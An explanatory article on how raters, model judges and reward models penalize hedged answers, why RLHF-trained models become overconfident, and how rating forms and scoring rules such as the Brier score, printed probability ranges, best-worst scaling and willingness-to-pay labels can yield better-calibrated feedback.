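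Overconfidence can also do lasting damage. In a separate 50-round game with feedback after each round, the AI sounded sure of five wrong answers early on. Players averaged 86% in the later rounds, even though the AI's wording matched its accuracy by then. They averaged 98% when the AI had instead hedged five right answers early on.

### When a hedge deserves a lower rating

Raters are sometimes right to mark down a hedge. "Paris may possibly be the capital of France" is a worse answer than "Paris is the capital of France". Hedges can also protect a model from being marked wrong, so *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, penalizes excess hedging. It allows more uncertain phrases in longer captions, but each one beyond the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five of them cut it by 39%. The penalty applies even when the image really is unclear.

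A penalty for hedging is a distortion only if hedged answers score lower than equally accurate unhedged ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) propose that a judge able to answer the question should score an unhedged right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer.

Developers' published guidelines set much the same standard. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, uses the same ranking, with "no answer" in the middle. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks them to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have.

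### Do raters mark hedges down?

Zhou and colleagues searched four public preference datasets for hedges and confident phrases. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, and they also preferred plain texts to confident ones. The raters seem to have disliked hedges without particularly liking confident phrases. One of the four datasets has "synthetic" in its name, so some of these preferences may not have come from people.

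This comparison didn't control for accuracy, and differences in accuracy could explain the whole difference. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%. If a rater compared one answer of each kind, ignored the hedges, picked the right answer when only one was right, and otherwise chose at random, they would still choose the unhedged answer about 62% of the time.

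*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) held accuracy fixed by adding hedges or confident phrases to answers without changing their content. Human judges who had a reference answer rated the answers by their correctness, not by how sure they sounded.

Raters often have no reference answer, so a hedge is one of the few clues they have to whether a response is correct. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 87% of one set of correct contributions from an AI partner when it didn't hedge them, and 49% when it did. The study's overall differences between these two conditions weren't statistically significant. Doubting a partner who sounds unsure is also reasonable when you can't check the answer. But if raters do this during training, a model that hedges honestly will lose reward on hedged answers that turn out to be right.

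### Reward models penalize hedges

Early tests used reward models that are now old. Zhou and colleagues tested one from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, each paired with an opening phrase but no answer, which is an unusual thing to score. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedges −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain openings and hedges implies that 99.7% of raters would prefer the plain one. Raters in the data showed only a slight preference.

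In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same response, one with a random confidence score from 0 to 3 and the other with a random score from 7 to 10. The models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, even when the response had been the worse one in its original pair.

Fein and colleagues found the same bias in newer reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions. The table gives averages across the four sets.

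| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9 points | 40% | 34% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 31 points | 28% | 5% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 23 points | 53% | 13% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 23 points | 52% | 26% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 27 points | 46% | 5% |

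A reward model that identified every right answer and followed the proposed order would score 100% in both of the last two columns. In the tests, an unhedged wrong answer often scored higher than a hedged right one. The first row is the model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. Its accuracy fell the least, but it picked the right answer only about half the time to begin with, which left less room for a drop.

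The penalty for hedging also depended little on whether the reward model ranked the answers correctly. Skywork-Llama 8B scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version 98% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 94% of the time on questions it got wrong.

The bias isn't universal. On one set of questions, AllenAI-Llama 8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time. The test also used only one fairly strong hedge, so it doesn't show how these models treat "probably" or "likely".

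### Model raters do it too

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* asked language models to judge whether GPT-4's answers to questions were correct, given a reference answer for each. Of the 1,000 GPT-4 answers, 844 were correct.

| Wording of the answer | Llama 3 8B: right answers accepted | Llama 3 8B: wrong answers rejected | Llama 3 70B: right answers accepted | Llama 3 70B: wrong answers rejected |
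|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.0% | 46.8% | 94.8% | 67.9% |
| Confident | 90.1% | 61.6% | 94.4% | 73.7% |
| Hedged | 47.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 76.2% |

The smaller model was more likely to reject an answer that contained hedges, whether the answer was right or wrong. Its overall accuracy fell from about 88% for plain answers to 54% for hedged ones. A few hedges may have looked like refusals, since one example began "I cannot provide a definitive answer".

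The larger model was much less affected. All five model raters in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones were generally less sensitive, so the best current models may do better. Developers who use a small, cheap model as a rater have more reason to worry about this effect.

### Does the bias reach the trained model?

Zhou and colleagues asked models from different stages of training to answer questions and express their certainty. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the versions trained without human feedback used more hedges than confident phrases, while the versions trained with it did the reverse. Leng and colleagues found a similar change in numerical confidence scores, which covered much of a scale from 0 to 10 before human feedback and were mostly near the top afterwards.

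A model can sound surer and still become better calibrated. Leng and colleagues say that ordinary training with a reward model made calibration worse, but in their results for Llama 3 8B, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 tests. On school math problems with step-by-step reasoning, the error fell from 44 points to 26 because accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, these figures imply that its average stated confidence rose slightly, from about 98.5% to 99.6%.

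Overconfidence could also come from an earlier stage of training. Developers usually train a model on example conversations before they use human preferences, and the model could pick up a confident style from those examples. Ulmer and colleagues counted confident phrases and hedges in four datasets of such examples and found more confident phrases in three of them, although many phrases were ambiguous.

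Training without human raters can also make models sound surer than they are. Developers often train models on math and factual questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This scheme neither penalizes wrong guesses nor rewards expressions of doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. On six other sets of questions, its calibration error rose from 40 points to 46.

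Whatever the cause, models still rarely hedge when they should. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge.

### Correcting the reward model

A developer can try to remove the bias from the reward model before using it. Leng and colleagues retrained theirs on two copies of each response, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. The reward model learned to prefer the high score on responses raters had chosen and the low score on those they had rejected.

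They also tried leaving the reward model alone and adjusting its output. They scored the answer without its stated confidence, compared that score with a running average, and added a bonus:

bonus = 2 × (score − average score) × (confidence − 0.5)

If an answer scores 1 point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its score and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. For an answer 1 point below average, the signs reverse. On one set of common-sense questions, this reduced Llama 3 8B's calibration error from 17 points to 5. But its AUROC stayed at 0.58, so its stated confidence was no better than before at separating right answers from wrong ones.

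The formula also rewards exaggeration. The bonus rises in a straight line with stated confidence, so a model that expects an above-average score does best by stating 100%, even if it is only fairly sure.

Fein and colleagues edited the reward model's internal activations. They averaged the activations for hedged answers and for plain ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations before the model calculated its score. The average loss of accuracy from hedging a right answer fell from 23 points to about zero, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

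After this change, Skywork-Llama 8B's preference between plain and hedged answers began to depend on whether it ranked the answers to a question correctly. It preferred the plain version of a right answer 65% of the time on questions where it ranked the answers correctly and 39% of the time where it didn't. Fein and colleagues didn't train chat models with the corrected reward models, so the effect on what users read is unknown.

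### Making honest confidence pay

When the right answer is known, a developer can reward honest confidence directly with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that states 90% gets a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

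Damani and colleagues gave their model 1 point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The table compares the model's expected reward under this rule and two alternatives for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. One alternative ignores confidence, and the other subtracts the absolute difference without squaring it.

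| Stated confidence | Correctness only | Minus the plain difference | Minus the squared difference (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The model does best by claiming to be certain if the penalty is the plain difference, but by stating 70% if it is the Brier score. Under the Brier score, stating the true probability p is always best, because a model that states q has an expected penalty of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p.

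If the Brier score were the only reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The extra point for a right answer gives the model a reason to give its best answer. If it states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², where p is the chance that the answer is right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of 0.49, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong one.

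The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it can't replace the Brier score because its penalty for confident errors has no limit. With it, an honest answer that has a 50% chance of being right would earn an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose.

These results are for models trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions about short passages. Damani and colleagues removed some of the relevant passages to create uncertainty.

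| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these rewards | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The new reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the error was still large, at 21 points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same kind of reward and also draws on the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

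A simple reward can teach a model when to say "I don't know". *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. Answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above λ / (1 + λ). That threshold is 50% when λ is 1, 80% when it is 4 and about 99% when it is 100. The developer sets how cautious the model should be by choosing λ, but the model learns only whether to answer, not how sure to sound.

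All these rewards require known correct answers, so they suit math and factual questions but can't be used to judge how confident a model should sound when it gives career advice.

### Teaching a model to hedge from a word table

Most users read words rather than the numbers that scoring rules produce. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, from October 2025, describes a way to train models to choose hedging words from a table of the probabilities people attach to them. The method doesn't need raters or an answer key.

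The researchers sampled ten answers from the model for each of 5,654 questions. They measured the model's confidence in an answer as the share of its other answers that didn't contradict it. They then looked up the matching word, had another model work it into the answer, and trained the original model on the results. This is part of the table, which they based on the averages from Vogel and colleagues:

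| Confidence | Word |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | Impossible |
| 20–30% | Unlikely |
| 40–55% | Possible |
| 55–70% | Likely |
| 80–90% | Very likely |
| 90–100% | Certain |

The faithfulness score measures how closely the model's wording matches its consistency, with 0.5 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect match. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.78, while accuracy fell from 23.6% to 21.9%. On two other sets of questions, accuracy fell by 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points.

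Faithfulness isn't calibration. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the method teaches it to call that answer "certain".

The method also relies on a table whose ranges don't always match how readers understand the words. The trained model would call an answer "likely" at 60% confidence, which would still sound too sure to the median reader in Kucharski's quiz, who took "likely" to mean 75%. "Possible" is worse, because some readers take it to mean an even chance and others a remote one. The table also gives each word the same range for every subject, although readers adjust the meaning for rare or serious events.

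The low end of the table causes a different problem, because the norms describe how people talk about the chance of an event, not how they offer an answer they doubt. In the main test, the trained model attached "impossible" or "almost impossible" to 54% of its answers. In one sampled answer, the model wrote that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell directed a certain film. A reader would take this to mean that he didn't direct it, but the model was giving his name as its answer.

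When the researchers tried a different table, with phrases such as "maybe" and "good chance", faithfulness rose slightly to 0.80, which shows that a model can learn more than one set of words. But they also changed the model rater's examples to match the new table, so the score doesn't measure whether readers would understand the words.

Duan and colleagues found that the numbers people assign to hedges often fit models' use of them poorly. Training a model on a table of these numbers can bring the two closer together, but later training may undo this. If a developer then trains the model with a reward model that penalizes "I'm not entirely sure", the new hedges will probably be among the first things it loses.

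## Which ways of asking raters reduce the distortion?

A developer can prevent some of these problems by changing the rating form. The form could define each word, ask for a number, ask raters to compare several responses, or ask how much an improvement is worth. Researchers have mostly tested these designs on other tasks, so how well they would work for AI feedback is partly a guess.

### A definition in a table or beside the word

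A lexicon helps only if people use it. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested this with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on an IPCC climate report, then gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers had in mind. One group saw only the words, another could click a button at any time to see the IPCC's table of definitions, and two more saw a range of numbers beside each word.

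Giving people the table of official ranges helped only a little. For the four main terms, 6.1% of the ranges they gave fell entirely within the official range without the table, and 13.5% did with it. For "very likely", which officially means over 90%, the figures were 3.1% and 6.0%. Budescu and colleagues proposed printing the range next to the word instead.

Their later study in 24 countries supports this proposal. According to Fordham University, most readers took "very likely" to mean about 70%, and adding numbers doubled the share of readings that fit the official meaning of the most extreme words. Wintle and colleagues report that readings matched the official meanings 40% of the time on average with printed ranges and 27% with a link to the table, which readers opened one time in eight. Printed ranges also made readings more alike across languages, which could help a developer whose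 raters work in several.

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 924 people, using sentences from US intelligence reports and the official US definitions. They measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5–20%. If someone answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

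| How readers saw the definitions | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimate inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Printed beside the word | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people who had a link to the table opened it, and they did so for an average of two of the eight sentences. Even among them, the overlap was only 44%.

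Printed ranges didn't solve the problem completely either. A reader who copied the printed range would have scored 100%, but the average score was 66%. Some people apparently kept their own idea of the word, or suspected that the writers had meant something else.

The benefit also seems to disappear when people can no longer see the numeric ranges. In a follow-up that asked what each word meant on its own, people who had just seen the official ranges gave much the same answers as those who hadn't. So a developer who explains the words during training but leaves the ranges off the rating form can't count on raters to apply the definitions.

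Printed ranges should also help raters choose a word, since a rater who has 70% in mind can look for the range that contains it. These experiments didn't test that, because their participants only interpreted other people's words.

### Definitions that fit ordinary usage

People may ignore a definition because it conflicts with how they normally use the word. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built lexicons from how people already interpreted the words. Each person gave a lowest, best and highest value for a word. The researchers turned each person's values into a membership curve, which shows how well each value fits the word. They then averaged the curves for each word and set the boundary between neighboring words where the averaged curves crossed.

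Suppose the average curve for "very unlikely" peaks at 10% and falls steadily to zero at 30%, while the curve for "unlikely" rises steadily from zero at 10% to an equal peak at 30%. They cross at 20%, so "very unlikely" would be the lexicon's term for probabilities below 20% and "unlikely" its term for those above.

Using answers from about 340 Americans, Ho and colleagues got these ranges:

| Term | IPCC definition | Range from people's own readings |
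|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | over 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 0–15% |

They then checked the ranges against how British and Australian readers had interpreted the climate sentences. The new ranges contained 50% of the British best estimates and 45% of the Australian ones, compared with 27% and 25% for the IPCC's definitions.

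This doesn't necessarily mean people would understand the new lexicon better. It fits more answers partly because some of its ranges are wider, and a lexicon that defined every word as 0–100% would fit them all. The new range for "likely" also starts at 40%, so a rater could call a claim "likely to be correct" while thinking it was probably wrong. A developer would have good reason to set a higher minimum for that word, even though this would depart from ordinary usage.

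The same method worked better for intelligence analysts. A lexicon based on 34 Canadian analysts contained 79% of the readings of 27 British ones, while the official US and British lexicons contained 53% and 56%. The Canadians made almost no distinction between "very likely" and "almost certainly", whose average peaks were 82.9% and 83.5%. If a form offers both terms, a developer may record a difference that raters didn't intend. Asking a few dozen raters what they mean by each word is a cheap way to find such pairs, so that the developer can drop one of the terms.

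### Asking for the number itself

A developer could avoid having to translate words into numbers by asking raters for a percentage. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) before testing how much information is lost when people use words instead of numbers.

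They used 888,328 percentage forecasts of world events from 1,832 people. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a category, as if the forecaster had used a word instead of a number, and recalculated the Brier score. The table shows how much worse the average score became.

| Categories after rounding | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Top 2% of forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
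| Two | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562% |
| Three | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Seven official US ranges | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6% |

The losses for the best forecasters look enormous because their errors were small to begin with. If someone gives a 95% chance to an event that happens, the penalty is 0.0025. Rounding to three categories turns the 95% into 83% and raises the penalty to 0.028, about 11 times as large.

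Most raters are probably more like the untrained people in the table than like the top forecasters. For them, seven well-defined categories would lose very little information, while a choice of "guessing", "probably" or "definitely" might lose more. Rare dangers are an exception, because the lowest official US range, 1–5%, puts a 1-in-100 chance of serious harm in the same category as a 1-in-20 chance.

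A common objection to percentages is that they imply false precision. In a textbook on intelligence, Mark Lowenthal asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from the analyst's conviction. Critics worry that readers will mistake a gut feeling for a measurement and act too boldly on it.

In *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words* (2016), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser had national security officials and online workers read about risky plans, such as a hostage rescue, with the chances given in either words or percentages. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the plan was 5.33 out of 7 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. Another group of officials showed no clear change in support for acting. Percentages didn't make people bolder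 or consistently change how confident they were in their decisions.

In a second experiment, people gave less accurate estimates in percentages than in words. Officials and online workers estimated the chances that statements about foreign policy were true. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer in percentages or by choosing one of seven phrases, then converted both kinds of answer to a common scale. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 13% worse than those who used words, and for online workers the gap was 11%. The gaps shrank to 6% and 4% when the researchers used the newer official definitions of the phrases.

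The main problem was overconfidence, especially among less accurate people. A form with seven phrases may reduce their overconfidence a little, because someone who avoids "almost certain" has to choose "very likely" instead.

The two studies address different questions, which is why they seem to conflict. Rounding a percentage afterwards discards information, while asking for a word from the start can lead some people to answer more cautiously. So for most raters, seven words with printed ranges may work about as well as percentages. Percentages make more sense for raters who have shown they can use them well, and for risks below a few percent.

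Resistance to numbers may also fade. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that wrote numbers beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011. Staff objected at first but got used to it.

### Choosing the best and worst of four

Percentages suit claims that somebody can eventually check, but not questions such as how bad a reply is. One alternative is to ask raters only for comparisons, without a scale.

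In best-worst scaling, each rater sees a small set of items, usually four, and picks the one with the most of some quality and the one with the least. It works like this:

1. The developer arranges the items in sets of four, so that each item appears in several sets with different companions.
2. Raters choose the best and worst item in each set.
3. An item's score is the share of times that raters chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst.

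If a rater looks at four items and picks A as best and D as worst, those two choices settle five of the six comparisons. A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. Only the order of B and C is unknown. If an item appears eight times and raters choose it as best five times and worst once, its score is (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale by having online workers judge how positive 3,207 English words and phrases were. They collected the same number of answers with each method, randomly split each method's answers in half, and checked how closely the rankings from the two halves matched. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale.

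The difference between best-worst scaling and ratings was larger when there were fewer answers or the phrases were harder to judge. For positive phrases that contain a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings.

One likely reason is that raters don't need thresholds. A strict rater and a lenient one will make the same choices if they agree on the order of the items.

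Best-worst scaling matched the rating scale's 0.95 with 30% as many answers (three per item instead of ten), but this saving might not carry over to AI feedback. Each best-worst answer requires the rater to read four items, which makes 12 readings instead of 10. The extra reading hardly matters with single words, but reading is most of the work if the items are long chatbot replies.

The scores also depend on what else is in the collection. Raters have to choose a worst reply even if every reply is harmless. Suppose four replies differ only in having zero, one, two or three typos. If everyone agrees on the order, the reply with no typos scores 1 and the one with three scores −1. A reply with deadly medical advice could also score −1 in another collection. The method therefore improves the ranking but doesn't show how large the differences are.

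Language models can also do best-worst scaling. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), people and language models chose the best and worst of four historical texts. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.40 between two of the people and 0.41 between GPT-4 and each of two people. The much smaller Ministral 8B had kappas of 0.30 and 0.46 with the same two people as GPT-4. The paper treats the resulting scores as evenly spaced, but counting choices doesn't guarantee even spacing.

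### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's example of the medical error and the typo shows why raters should be asked about size. They ask for a person's willingness to pay, the most that person would spend to get something. They used this question to collect CardinalPrefs, a public dataset of more than 25,000 comparisons.

For each pair of responses, the rater chose the better one and entered the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one. In one pair, the worse response to a question about data structures was just an error message, and the rater entered 6.34. In another, both responses explained "nuclear family" correctly but one was more formal and informative, and the rater entered 0.13.

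The five labelers said that entering an amount made each comparison take about 6–10% longer, which is little extra time for the information gained.

Dollar amounts have a clear advantage over strength labels because $5 is five times $1, whatever the prompt is about. Whitfill and Slocum train the reward gap to equal the amount, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between them. If the amount is 2, gaps of 1 and 3 both get a penalty of 1, and a gap of 2 gets none. A margin, by contrast, keeps pushing the gap wider.

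Some people spend more freely than others, so researchers can divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. A rater who enters $1, $2 and $6 then counts the same as one who enters $10, $20 and $60 for the same pairs. But only one person labeled each pair in the training data, so if one rater happened to receive more pairs with dangerous errors, this adjustment would shrink real differences. The dataset also mixes two kinds of label, because some raters compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1 instead of giving an amount of money.

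### Why a record of wins isn't enough

Whitfill and Slocum support their case by proving that no training method can always find the model a developer would most prefer if the only data is which response won each comparison.

The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a medical question and the other writes the better poem. Two developers agree on both judgments, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. They would record the same wins, so any method would choose the same model for both developers, and one developer would get the wrong model. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because their records would still be identical.

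The theorem covers only binary choices. Strength labels can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. The developer who cares about medicine could mark the medical answer "much better" and the poem "slightly better", while the other developer did the reverse, and their records would then differ. But if both developers marked both improvements "much better", their records would be identical again.

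A second theorem shows that enough willingness-to-pay labels would always lead to the right model. It assumes that the labels are accurate and cover every prompt and response, and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the rater.

### Do the amounts measure value?

To check that the amounts weren't just noise, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the amounts and another only on which response won. They then compared each model's reward gaps with the amounts raters had given for other pairs. The squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on amounts.

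This result shows that a model can partly predict the amounts raters will enter, but it can't show that those amounts measure quality, because the predictions were scored against the amounts themselves. If raters always offered more for longer responses, a model could learn to do the same and get a low error. The comparison also favored the model trained on amounts, because it was tested on the task it was trained for.

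Another experiment provides better evidence because it tested the methods against a different standard, the raters' overall preference between two models. The models differed on only three prompts, and raters gave amounts for each prompt before choosing the model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts led to the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on wins. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the amounts led to the preferred model 91.7% of the time, and wins did so 33.3% of the time. The same people gave the amounts and the overall preferences, so some may have tried to make their preferences consistent with the amounts they had already entered.

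The effects on a full chat model were smaller. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 2023 on CardinalPrefs, it favored the preferred response in 51.6% of new pairs, compared with 51.1% for a model trained on wins. Training on amounts did better where the responses differed in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse where they differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%), which is roughly what a method that prioritizes large improvements should do. The CardinalPrefs model's win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, was 5.9%, up from 3.8%.

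The raters also never paid the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 review of experiments to argue that what people say they would pay is usually close to what they do pay. But that may not hold for a better chatbot reply, which is an odd thing to buy, particularly for a rater who has no use for the answer.

Exaggeration does harm only when it is uneven, because dividing by the standard deviation removes uniform exaggeration. Suppose a rater would pay $1, $2 and $10 for three improvements, and only the third is to a reply about health. If the rater exaggerates only about health and enters $1, $2 and $30, the health improvement will count for three times as much as it should relative to the others. Charging raters real money for a small random sample of their choices would show how serious this problem is.

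### Descriptions, shared examples and hidden numbers

If a developer prefers a rating scale, the description of each point should refer to things that raters can check. Whitfill and Slocum asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate the importance of quality differences from 1 to 10, and described a 5 as "moderate and noticeable" and a 10 as "very significant and crucial". These descriptions explain one set of intensity words with another. A description such as "contains an error that could lead someone to take the wrong dose" leaves less room for interpretation.

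Putting example words on a rating scale doesn't guarantee consistent answers. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's nine-point scale had example words at both ends and in the middle. When they asked the same person to rate a term again, minutes or days later, the answer changed 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points. They didn't test a scale without examples, so the examples may still have helped.

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of fixed cases that everyone rates along with the real ones. Survey researchers use them to compare people who interpret the same scale differently. For AI feedback, the vignettes could be three replies with known faults. Here two raters score them from 1 (not bad) to 7 (extremely bad), then score a new reply:

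| Rater | Minor fault | Serious fault | Dangerous fault | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Strict | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The two raters scored the new reply 3 and 6, but both placed it between the serious fault and the dangerous one, so they may have the same opinion of it despite the large gap in scores. Statistical models can use such answers to estimate each rater's thresholds more precisely.

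Vignettes work only if raters treat them like any other reply and agree on their order. If a rater gives all three the same score, the developer learns almost nothing from them. Vignettes take up rating time, but a developer can reuse the same ones for every rater. NVIDIA could have used them to learn whether its two HelpSteer3 contractors applied strong words differently or received different kinds of prompts.

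For the PRISM dataset, released in 2024, about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies with a slider that ran from "terrible" to "perfect". The software recorded a number that they couldn't see. Hiding the number prevents printed values from influencing raters and makes it harder for them to aim for round numbers. But "terrible" can still mean different things to different people, and the slider's starting position can still affect the answer.

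Developers may also be able to estimate the strength of a preference without asking. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses clues such as how long a rater takes to choose, since people often decide faster when the difference is obvious. It compares these clues only within groups where they should mean roughly the same thing, because one rater may read faster than another. The method adds no work for raters, but the paper suggests that response times may be more useful in simpler rating tasks than in the one it studied.

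Better wording can't give raters an opinion they don't have. When answers fail every test of consistency, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends revising the question or excluding those answers. Any of these designs could include a "no preference" option, so that fewer raters have to invent a preference.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What it fixes | Main cost | Tests in AI feedback | Tests elsewhere |
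|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range printed beside each word | Different readings of a word | Space on the form | None in these studies | Large experiments in many countries, but with readers |
| Percentage | Lost detail, especially for rare events | More overconfidence | Image labels only | Forecasts and officials' estimates, with mixed results |
| Best-worst choice | Strictness and different thresholds | More reading, and no measure of size | None on chatbot replies | More reliable than ratings for words and phrases |
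| Willingness to pay | Missing information about size | 6–10% more time | One dataset with five raters | Long use in economics |
| Described scale points | Vague steps | Writing and testing the descriptions | None in these studies | Weak evidence from three example words |
| Anchoring vignettes | Strictness and different thresholds | Extra ratings from everyone | None in these studies | Long use in surveys |
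| Slider with hidden number | The pull of printed numbers | Scores with no stated meaning | Used in PRISM, without a comparison group | None in these studies |

### One question, three designs

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether a child can take two cold medicines together. The reply says yes, although both contain the same painkiller and the combined dose could be too high. A simple form might ask "How bad is this reply?" and offer answers from "not bad" to "very bad". One rater might judge how often parents would follow the advice, another how ill the child could become, and a third how careless the mistake was.

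With printed ranges, the developer has to say whether the question is about how likely harm is or how serious it would be. The form could ask, "If a parent followed this reply, how likely is it that the child would need medical treatment?" The options could be "remote (under 1 in 1,000)", "low (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100)", "moderate (1 in 100 to 1 in 10)" and "high (over 1 in 10)". A doctor could check the answer, but the developer needs a separate question about how serious the harm would be.

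With best-worst scaling, the form would show four replies to the parent and ask, "Which reply would do the most harm if the parent followed it, and which would do the least?" A strict rater and a lenient one could easily agree on this. The answers would rank the replies, but wouldn't show whether even the worst was dangerous.

To measure willingness to pay, the form would show the reply next to a corrected version and ask, "What is the most you would pay for the parent to receive the corrected version instead?" If a rater says $50 for this correction and 10 cents to fix a typo in another reply, the developer can record that the first correction matters 500 times as much. However, the rater might not actually pay the $50.

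## Can verbal ratings be corrected after they are collected?

A developer who has already collected ratings can't change the rating form, but can still adjust for the way each rater used it. The methods range from simple arithmetic on each rater's scores to models that estimate all raters' strictness at once. Most need some items that several raters have judged, and many feedback datasets have very few.

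### Putting raters on one scale

The simplest correction is standardization, which restates each rating relative to that rater's other ratings:

standardized rating = (rating − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

Suppose Dana and Eli rate the same three replies from 1 to 10:

| Rater | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
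| Eli | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Either rater, standardized | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Eli is stricter and uses less of the scale, but after standardization the two raters agree exactly.

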